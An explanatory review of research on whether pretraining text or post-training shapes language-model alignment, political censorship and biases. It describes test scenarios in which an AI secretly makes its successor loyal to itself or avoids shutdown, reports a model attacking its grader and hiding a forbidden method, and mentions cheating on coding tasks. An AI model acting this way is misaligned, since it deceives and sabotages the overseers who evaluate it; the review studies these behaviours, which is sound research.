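A model asked to act as an AI assistant can also draw on the text about AI systems in its corpus, and much of that text is science fiction or warnings. To test whether this text makes models misaligned, Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from an unfiltered corpus and one from a corpus with most text about AI removed. The other two learned from the unfiltered corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

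The researchers wrote 4,174 test questions with the help of Claude Opus 4.5, based on articles, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The misaligned option always has some practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

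The synthetic documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which came from the textbook. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after post-training. All four versions received the same post-training. In every prompt, the researchers told the model that it was an AI.

| Training text | Base model | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training | After post-training, held-out questions |
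|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 41 | 39 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 26 |
| Misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Aligned AI added | 9 | 6 | 12 | 10 |

Documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect on the base model, and it carried over to the held-out questions. Documents about misaligned AI had a small effect that did not carry over. This may be because the unfiltered corpus already contained many descriptions of bad AI systems and very few of good ones.

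The documents had a stronger effect when Tice and colleagues added them only in the last billion tokens of training rather than throughout, even though they used about a tenth as many. The misaligned rate was then 1% with the good documents and 74% with the bad ones.

The result for filtering is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers wanted to catch nearly every negative portrayal of AI, so their word list removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, including many documents about software, biology and the military. They replaced this text with repeated documents from the rest of the corpus, so the filtered and unfiltered models differed in more than their knowledge of AI. The filtered model also scored worse on a personality test for traits such as psychopathy, which the researchers attributed to a poor understanding of what an "AI system" is.

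### The odd result after post-training

Post-training changed three of the four models only slightly, but it cut the misaligned rate of the fourth, which had learned from misaligned examples throughout pretraining, from 51% to 27%. That was well below the unfiltered model's 41%. When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, the two models' rates were 21% and 34%. The model trained on aligned examples still had the lowest rate, at 9%.

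Tice and colleagues suggest that bad examples early in training make bad behaviour easier for post-training to correct, and Li and colleagues explained their 4chan results similarly. But the benefit disappeared when the misaligned documents came late in training. Models trained this way still chose the misaligned option about 47% of the time after post-training, more often than the unfiltered model did. A model may need a long time to form a clear concept of misbehaviour, or late documents may influence its behaviour too strongly for the same post-training to undo.

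The result could also be due to chance. The researchers could afford only one training run per version, at roughly $35,000 each, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. This model's misalignment rate also dropped early in mid-training, while it was still training on misaligned documents, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

For comparison, among ordinary models that had been through their own post-training, Llama 2 7B chose the misaligned option 19% of the time, OLMo 3 7B 13% and OLMo 2 7B 8%, all with the prompt that asks for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. OLMo 2 did about as well as the model trained on aligned examples, so synthetic documents about good AI are evidently not the only way to get a low score. The comparison can't show why OLMo 2 scored low, because its corpus and post-training were also different.

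### What a multiple-choice test can measure

Each question has two answers, so guessing gives 50%. The unfiltered base model's 45% is close to that. The model could have a weak preference for good behaviour, or it could mostly have failed to follow the questions.

Small models also tend to favour either the first or the second answer, regardless of content. Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders, so this habit pulls a model's misaligned rate towards 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest habit, which could explain some of the gap between it and the filtered model. The effect is probably small, because with most prompts the models picked the first answer between 40% and 60% of the time. A model that automatically picked the first answer to a fifth of the questions, and otherwise behaved like the filtered model, would pick the first answer 60% of the time. Its misaligned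 rate would be about 35%, compared with 31% for the filtered model.

The synthetic documents resemble the test much more closely than natural text does. For each question they covered, about 2,800 documents showed an AI facing a similar situation, considering the wrong action and explaining why it chose the right one. The held-out questions come from a different source but deal with the same kinds of risk. Fiction, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, had much less effect. Anthropic had better results with stories about AIs behaving admirably, which it lists among the techniques it found surprisingly effective for Claude. Claude is far more capable, so it may be better at applying a story to a new situation.

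OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is the most direct check on whether the effect extends beyond the test. OpenAI took a pretrained model the size of its o4-mini and trained copies of it on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, one copy on aligned examples and another on misaligned ones. A third copy received none of these documents. OpenAI then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but gave none of them safety training.

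On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three chose the aligned answer much more often than the smaller models had. In ordinary conversations, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly behaved similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. In one test of concern for people's well-being, the model trained on misaligned documents did better. When the models acted as agents, such as on coding tasks they could complete only by cheating, their average scores were about the same.

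OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment may help simply by drawing a model's attention to the subject, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly. That would also fit the odd result after post-training. Alternatively, the documents may help models recognise when they are being tested, in which case the better scores would be weaker evidence of how the models behave in use.

Later training can also override a tendency that a model picked up from documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by the rules of a charter or by the lowest price. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about AI systems that follow the charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to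 the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured price over the charter, it followed the charter only 13% of the time.

In conversation, the two versions of the model were nearly indistinguishable, and both continued to endorse the charter. So a model can express the values in its training documents but act on different values. However, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents. Both results suggest that earlier text matters most where post-training leaves a question open.

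### The case for alignment by default

Some writers argue that human-written text makes a language model partly aligned without anyone trying to align it. An early essay, *Alignment By Default*, considered whether a powerful enough model would learn human values from data, and estimated about a 10% chance that AI development would turn out well this way.

Harry Law is more optimistic in *Alignment By Default?*, a 2026 Cosmos Institute essay. He criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Law accepts the thesis as a matter of logic but thinks it is misleading when applied to language models.

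Law argues that to predict what people write next, a model has to learn that a promise binds the speaker, an accusation calls for a reply, and an excuse implies that a standard exists. In learning these relations, it also learns a good deal about what people consider fair or harmful. He thinks a model can't learn the language and stay indifferent to the norms, because its skill consists in applying them. In his view, post-training then selects among norms the model already has. He accepts that these norms depend on the makeup of the corpus, so moderation could affect them.

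The refusals of LLaMA 1 and Pythia are some of the best evidence for this view, since ChatGPT can't have caused them. Law also predicts that larger models should be more aligned. *Are base models aligned by default?* tested this on five Qwen3 base models, using 28 scenarios in which a user asks for something harmful, such as an email that impersonates a bank. Each scenario ended with "I would choose to", and the paper compared the probability of words like "refuse" with that of words like "help" or "draft". The refusing words' share rose from 4% in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 76% in the largest (14 billion).

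The measure behind that trend is fragile. In the largest model, the listed words of both kinds together had only about 15% of the probability. The score also depends on which words are listed. In a scenario about an essay with fake citations, the largest model got a perfect score even though "write", which would have meant going along with the request, was more likely than "refuse". "Write" wasn't on the list, and including it would lower the score to about 55%. If Qwen3's pretraining text contained instruction data, as Qwen2's did, the larger models may just have learned more from it.

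Other evidence shows that pretraining makes models humanlike, but not necessarily well behaved. Law cites research in which base models predicted people's choices in repeated games, including retaliation, far better than post-trained models did. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found a similar pattern across many psychology experiments, and the gap between base and post-trained models has widened in newer generations. The paper suggests that base models may also capture human biases, which reasoning training then overwrites.

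Law accepts that models can inherit bad conduct as well as good. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Mythos had attacked another model that was grading its work, and had hidden its use of a forbidden method. Law compares this to a desperate professional taking shortcuts, and argues that it looks nothing like a machine with alien goals. That may be right, but a system with access to many computers can still do serious damage from ordinary human motives.

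Law also cites a 2024 finding that models tend to revert towards their pretraining behaviour when further training weakens their post-training. Tice and colleagues tested for this by training their finished models on another 728 million tokens of code and multiple-choice questions. Misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels.

Law himself raises the most fundamental objection, that a model can know a norm without being bound by it, just as an actor can play a saint and a villain equally well without being a saint. He answers that this knowledge still gives post-training something to work with. This is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than alignment by default, because the prompt and post-training still determine which character the model plays.

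Law names two findings that would count against his view. One is that a system trained without any human language, demonstrations or feedback is as easy to align as a language model. The other is that base models show no more tendency towards human behaviour under one prompt than under another. Pythia has already passed the second test, since its refusal rate rose from 13% to 100% when the prompt described a polite assistant. But a model that could act as a villain just as readily would pass it too. A harder test would measure how base models of different sizes, trained only on text that people wrote, behave without such a description.

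## How can the effect of the environment be separated from the effect of training?

The most reliable method is to pretrain the same model on two different corpora, give both versions the same post-training, and test each version before and after that step. Researchers rarely do this because it requires pretraining a model at least twice. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons that need less computation, each of which depends on an assumption that may be wrong. Even the full experiment may not fully separate the two effects, because the effect of post-training can depend on the pretraining text.

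### Why comparing finished chatbots fails

Suppose a Chinese chatbot refuses to discuss a protest and an American one describes it. The two chatbots differ in their training corpus, post-training and system prompt, and either company may run a separate program that blocks certain questions or answers. Any of these could explain the refusal.

Some of these differences have nothing to do with what a model learned. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 1,118 sensitive queries to 15 models through connections in 12 countries. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused or evaded queries about German politics at a rate 74% higher when they came from India than when the same queries came from Brazil. Google presumably runs the same model for both countries, so the cause is probably outside the model. DeepSeek was also evasive 15.2% more often when it ran on the researchers'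 own computers than through the company's service.

The wording of a refusal gives a clue to its source. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) attribute error messages and word-for-word identical refusals to a separate filter, and refusals that vary in wording to the model's own training. This rule can fail because training can also teach a model a stock sentence, as happened with Meta's BlenderBot.

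Another clue is whether models trained on a model's outputs also learn its refusals. *R1dacted* (2025) collected more than 10,000 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored, and found that some of the censorship carried over to models trained on R1's outputs. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the behaviour persists across languages, and concludes that DeepSeek built it in during training and didn't rely only on a filter around the model. This evidence doesn't show whether the behaviour came from the corpus or from post-training.

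### Nine models and 145 political questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) tried to answer that question using finished models. They asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in 100 separate conversations per question. The questions covered events that censors had removed from social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and topics of Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually.

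When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when refusals were excluded, and some of their answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

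Pan and Xu believe that Chinese companies deliberately restrict their models to comply with government rules. The main alternative explanation is that the models learned from a censored web. To compare these explanations, Pan and Xu repeated the questions in English with every model except Ernie Bot. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, refusals should be much more common in Chinese than in English. Models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

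This reasoning assumes that Chinese training text mostly affects a model's Chinese answers, which is only partly true. The state news that Waight and colleagues added to Llama 2's training also changed its English answers, though less than its Chinese ones. A Chinese company may also train on a larger share of Chinese text, which could make its models refuse more often in both languages. Given the small gap between languages, censored text is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it could be part of it.

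Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, and the Chinese models refused these much less often. This makes it unlikely that the models were simply less capable or refused everything readily. It is weaker evidence against censored training text as the cause. The researchers had checked that information on these topics was available on Baidu, a censored search engine, so a model trained only on censored text would also do better on them.

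Their definition of refusal causes a similar problem. It includes short answers containing phrases such as "I cannot" and "sorry", but also "I do not know", which a model might write because its training text contained nothing on the subject.

The timing of ChatGLM's release fits Pan and Xu's explanation. The version they tested came out before China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, and it refused far less often than the Chinese models released later. But it is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could also explain the difference.

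A company can also deliberately restrict a model by censoring its training text. In 2025, China's internet regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for web crawling. A company can comply with a censor by changing its corpus, its post-training or its output filter, and Pan and Xu's tests can't show which of these it changed.

The researchers acknowledge that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals, and that training text may have contributed. Deliberate restriction still seems the best explanation for most of them, because American models also learn from the Chinese web but hardly ever refused. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong. A lack of training text is unlikely to explain that refusal, since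 people write a great deal about visiting the Great Wall.

### The same model in two languages

Asking one model the same question in two languages removes most differences between companies, so Waight and colleagues used this design to look for the influence of state media. The design depends on the developer's post-training and filters working equally well in both languages, and they often don't. Lipphardt and colleagues found evasive or partial answers to 14.3% of queries in German and 24.9% in Zulu, and they suspect that a lack of Zulu training text may be one reason.

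Comparing two scripts of one language reduces this problem. Noels and colleagues cite research in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but not in Traditional Chinese, which is standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A Western developer has little reason to post-train its model to treat the two scripts differently, so the text the model learned from is a more convincing explanation for this gap than for one between Chinese and English.

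### Before and after post-training

If a behaviour is absent from a base model but present in the finished one, post-training seems the obvious cause. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and finished versions of seven open models, four from Chinese companies and three from Western ones. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They asked about each dispute with the countries in both orders, and also asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a habit of picking the first answer would cancel out.

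The score is the logarithm of the odds that a model sides with China. A score of 0 is neutral, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, indistinguishable from neutral. The post-trained version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1. It also preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland, so it wasn't just repeating facts about real countries.

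Post-training moved all three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. If each model had been equally likely to move either way, a result at least this lopsided would occur 12.5% of the time. Only Qwen ended up clearly favourable to China.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found a related difference inside Qwen2.5. The researchers trained the base version to reproduce the post-trained version's internal activations on harmless text. The two then matched on most subjects but still differed sharply on politically sensitive Chinese topics. The same procedure produced no such difference in Llama 2. This also suggests that the difference comes from post-training, though it doesn't show that Alibaba intended it.

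The design assumes that a base model can express its preferences in the test. One of Bladon and Bent's base models, Mistral 7B, gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its score means little. The other base models did choose between the answers, but a base model that doesn't follow the question would also look neutral. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), which measured left-right politics, has the same problem. The base models it tested were close to neutral and the post-trained ones leaned left, but the base models' answers were so poor that their positions were very uncertain. Bladon and Bent accept that post-training may sometimes reveal a preference that was already in the base model.

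Bladon and Bent's own figures suggest that the base models had learned something from Chinese text. All seven were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by about 0.3 on average, and post-training didn't reliably widen this gap. The translation may have contributed to it, though, because the researchers had Claude translate the disputes in the style of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

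Post-training also has several stages, and a single before-and-after comparison can't show which one matters. Researchers can compare the stages if developers release a copy of the model from each one. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested copies of OLMo 2 1B for social stereotypes using pairs of sentences, where a score of 0.5 means no preference for the stereotyped sentence. The score was 0.591 after training on example conversations, 0.599 after training on preferences and 0.594 after 1,400 steps of reinforcement learning, so the later stages made almost no difference to this model's stereotypes.

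### Swapping the post-training data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a behaviour follows the base model or the post-training data. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan, and repeated each pairing three times with different random seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases in the trained models, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate.

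Each trained model then had a list of 32 scores, which the researchers treated as a point in space. If post-training data determines the biases, models trained on the same collection should lie close together. If pretraining determines them, models with the same base should. To compare the two groupings, they used the silhouette score. For one model, with $a$ as its average distance to the others in its group and $b$ as its average distance to the other group, the score is

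$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The average is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by post-training data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. Models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base, compared with about 4% for models with the same post-training data. The base model therefore mattered more, but the groups overlapped a lot. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on shared collections showed the same pattern.

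The results also show a weakness in before-and-after comparisons. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their original post-training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Someone comparing only these scores would attribute both changes to post-training. But when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the models' post-training data, most OLMo versions stayed negative and most T5 versions stayed positive, which suggests that the base model largely determined the direction of the bias that post-training brought out.

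Qwen's preference for China could have a similar origin. To find out, researchers would have to apply Qwen's post-training to another company's base model, but companies disclose too little about their post-training for outsiders to do this.

OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in their corpora, so a behaviour that follows the base model in the swap doesn't necessarily come from the text that model was trained on. To save money, the researchers trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices may have weakened post-training. Tulu-2 and Flan also mostly teach a model to follow instructions, and a collection designed to change a particular behaviour might have had a larger effect.

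### Four results from one experiment

Changing only the corpus avoids the problem of different architectures. Tice and colleagues did this with four versions of one model, testing each before and after the same post-training. The table shows how often two of the versions chose the misaligned option before and after post-training. The last row shows results for the same post-trained models as the row above, but with a more encouraging prompt.

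| Stage and prompt | Unfiltered text | Documents about aligned AI added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, told it is an AI | 44.7% | 9.2% | 35.5 points |
| Post-trained, told it is an AI assistant | 41.0% | 12.4% | 28.6 points |
| Post-trained, told it is a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant | 33.5% | 9.3% | 24.2 points |

The first two rows are the closest match, although their prompts still differ slightly. Together, the added documents and post-training lowered the rate from 44.7% to 12.4%, a drop of 32.3 points. There are two correct ways to divide this drop, depending on which is counted first. If the documents are counted first, they lowered the rate by 35.5 points and post-training then raised it by 3.2. If post-training is counted first, it lowered the rate by 3.7 points and the documents lowered it by the other 28.6.

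They disagree because post-training had a different effect on each model. Let $Y_{ep}$ be the misaligned rate, where $e$ is 1 if the corpus included the added documents and $p$ is 1 after post-training. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of post-training:

$$I = (Y_{11} - Y_{10}) - (Y_{01} - Y_{00}).$$

Here $I$ is $(12.4 - 9.2) - (41.0 - 44.7) = 6.9$ points. If $I$ were zero, the order of counting wouldn't matter. Averaging the results of the two orders is a common way to get a single answer, and it attributes about 32 points to the documents and almost none to post-training. But the average is only a convention, and it hides that post-training helped one model and slightly harmed the other.

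The estimate is also uncertain. Variation between prompt wordings alone gives the interaction a standard error of about 3 points, and Tice and colleagues trained each version only once.

The more encouraging prompt makes post-training look more effective. The unfiltered model's rate falls 11.2 points, from 44.7% before post-training to 33.5% after it with this prompt, while the other model's rate stays at about 9%. But the base model never received that prompt. Switching the post-trained model from the plain prompt to the encouraging one lowered its rate by 7.5 points, so only 3.7 of the 11.2 points come from post-training under the plain prompt. A company that compares its base model with a finished product could easily credit post-training with the prompt's effect, because the product comes with a carefully written system prompt.

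The apparent size of the interaction also depends on the scale. A model with a misaligned rate of 9% can't improve by 11 percentage points. In the unfiltered model, post-training and the encouraging prompt together multiplied the odds of a misaligned choice by about 0.62. The same proportional reduction in the odds would have lowered the other model's rate from 9.2% to about 6%. That model didn't improve at all, so there is an interaction on either scale, but it looks much larger in percentage points.

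The effect of post-training varied even more across the whole experiment. The same conversations and preferences lowered the rate by 24 points in the model that had learned from documents about misaligned AI, and by about 4 points in the unfiltered model. Post-training might have accounted for more of the improvement if it had included more safety examples about deception and power-seeking.

### Tracing answers to documents

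Researchers who can't afford to train new models can look for a behaviour's source in the training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for three families of open models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They used a classifier to measure whether political documents in each corpus supported or opposed eight kinds of policy, such as more environmental protection or stricter migration rules. They then asked the models to respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, 2,160 times each.

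The models' positions closely matched those in their training text, with an average correlation of 0.88. The match was already strong in OLMo 3's base model, at 0.91 to 0.92, and rose only to 0.96 after training on example conversations. For these broad political positions, post-training mostly strengthened a leaning the base model already had. This contrasts with Bladon and Bent's results, but the topics differ. Developers may also be more likely to give a model a new attitude to their own country than to welfare spending.

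A correlation across eight policies can't show that the text caused the positions. The pretraining corpora were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's positions would probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. The classifier was itself a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, and may have some of the leanings it was used to measure.

Developers had filtered the corpora very differently, yet left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all of them, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. Filtering changed the strength of some positions but not their direction. In the conversations used to post-train OLMo 3, the ratio was higher, at 6.3 to 1, although a smaller share of the conversations was political.

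Tracing is also unreliable when there are few documents to find. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared OLMo's views on 32 US Supreme Court cases with documents about them. It found no significant correlation with the post-training data, but it could easily have missed a connection because only 15 of the cases appeared in one post-training collection and 10 in the other. To establish that particular documents matter, researchers would have to remove them and retrain the model, which tracing was meant to avoid.

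### Does post-training wear off?

The relative effects of environment and training may also change after a model's release. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that further training tends to return a post-trained model to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity. Pretrained models tend to keep their original behaviour during alignment training (resistance), and the more thoroughly developers align a model, the faster it reverts when someone trains it in the opposite direction (rebound).

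Their explanation relies on the link between prediction and compression. A program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits, so researchers can measure how well a model has learned a dataset by how much it compresses it. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining text, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $D_3$ a small amount of new text. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model compresses $D_1$ and $D_2$. As the amount of new text grows relative to the alignment data, $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, both get worse, and Ji and colleagues derive that

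$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}.$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means the two sides grow at the same rate, up to a constant factor. If the pretraining text is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, training on new text should damage what the model learned from the alignment data roughly a thousand times faster than what it learned from the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

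In one set of experiments, performance on the alignment data dropped quickly at first, then much more slowly as the model approached its pretraining behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining text. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* reports that some training examples cause much more of this return to pretraining behaviour than others, so the effect doesn't depend only on the amount of new text.

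The derivation assumes the model learned from all three datasets at once, but real training happens in sequence. Tice and colleagues' documents changed their base model most when they came last, even though there were far fewer of them, which a theory based only on dataset size would not predict.

Their finished models also kept roughly the same misalignment rates through further training, although $k$ was around 140 (about 550 billion tokens of pretraining compared with 4 billion of example conversations). This is only weak evidence against elasticity, because post-training had barely changed most of these models' answers, so there was little to reverse.

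There is also some dispute about what reversal means. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training a model on positive film reviews, then training it in the opposite direction until its behaviour score returned to the starting level. The model still predicted the original reviews better than it had before any training on them. With 1,024 steps of the original training before the reversal, its average log-probability per token was −2.874, compared with −3.000 for the base model. Models with more of the original training also relearned the behaviour faster. A pull towards pretraining doesn't explain these remaining effects, so a model that behaves like its base version may still be easier to realign.

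If elasticity holds for commercial models, post-training will appear to have a larger effect in a test at release than in a test after customers have trained the model further. Maini and colleagues, for example, saw the effects of their different pretraining corpora only after training the finished models on school mathematics.
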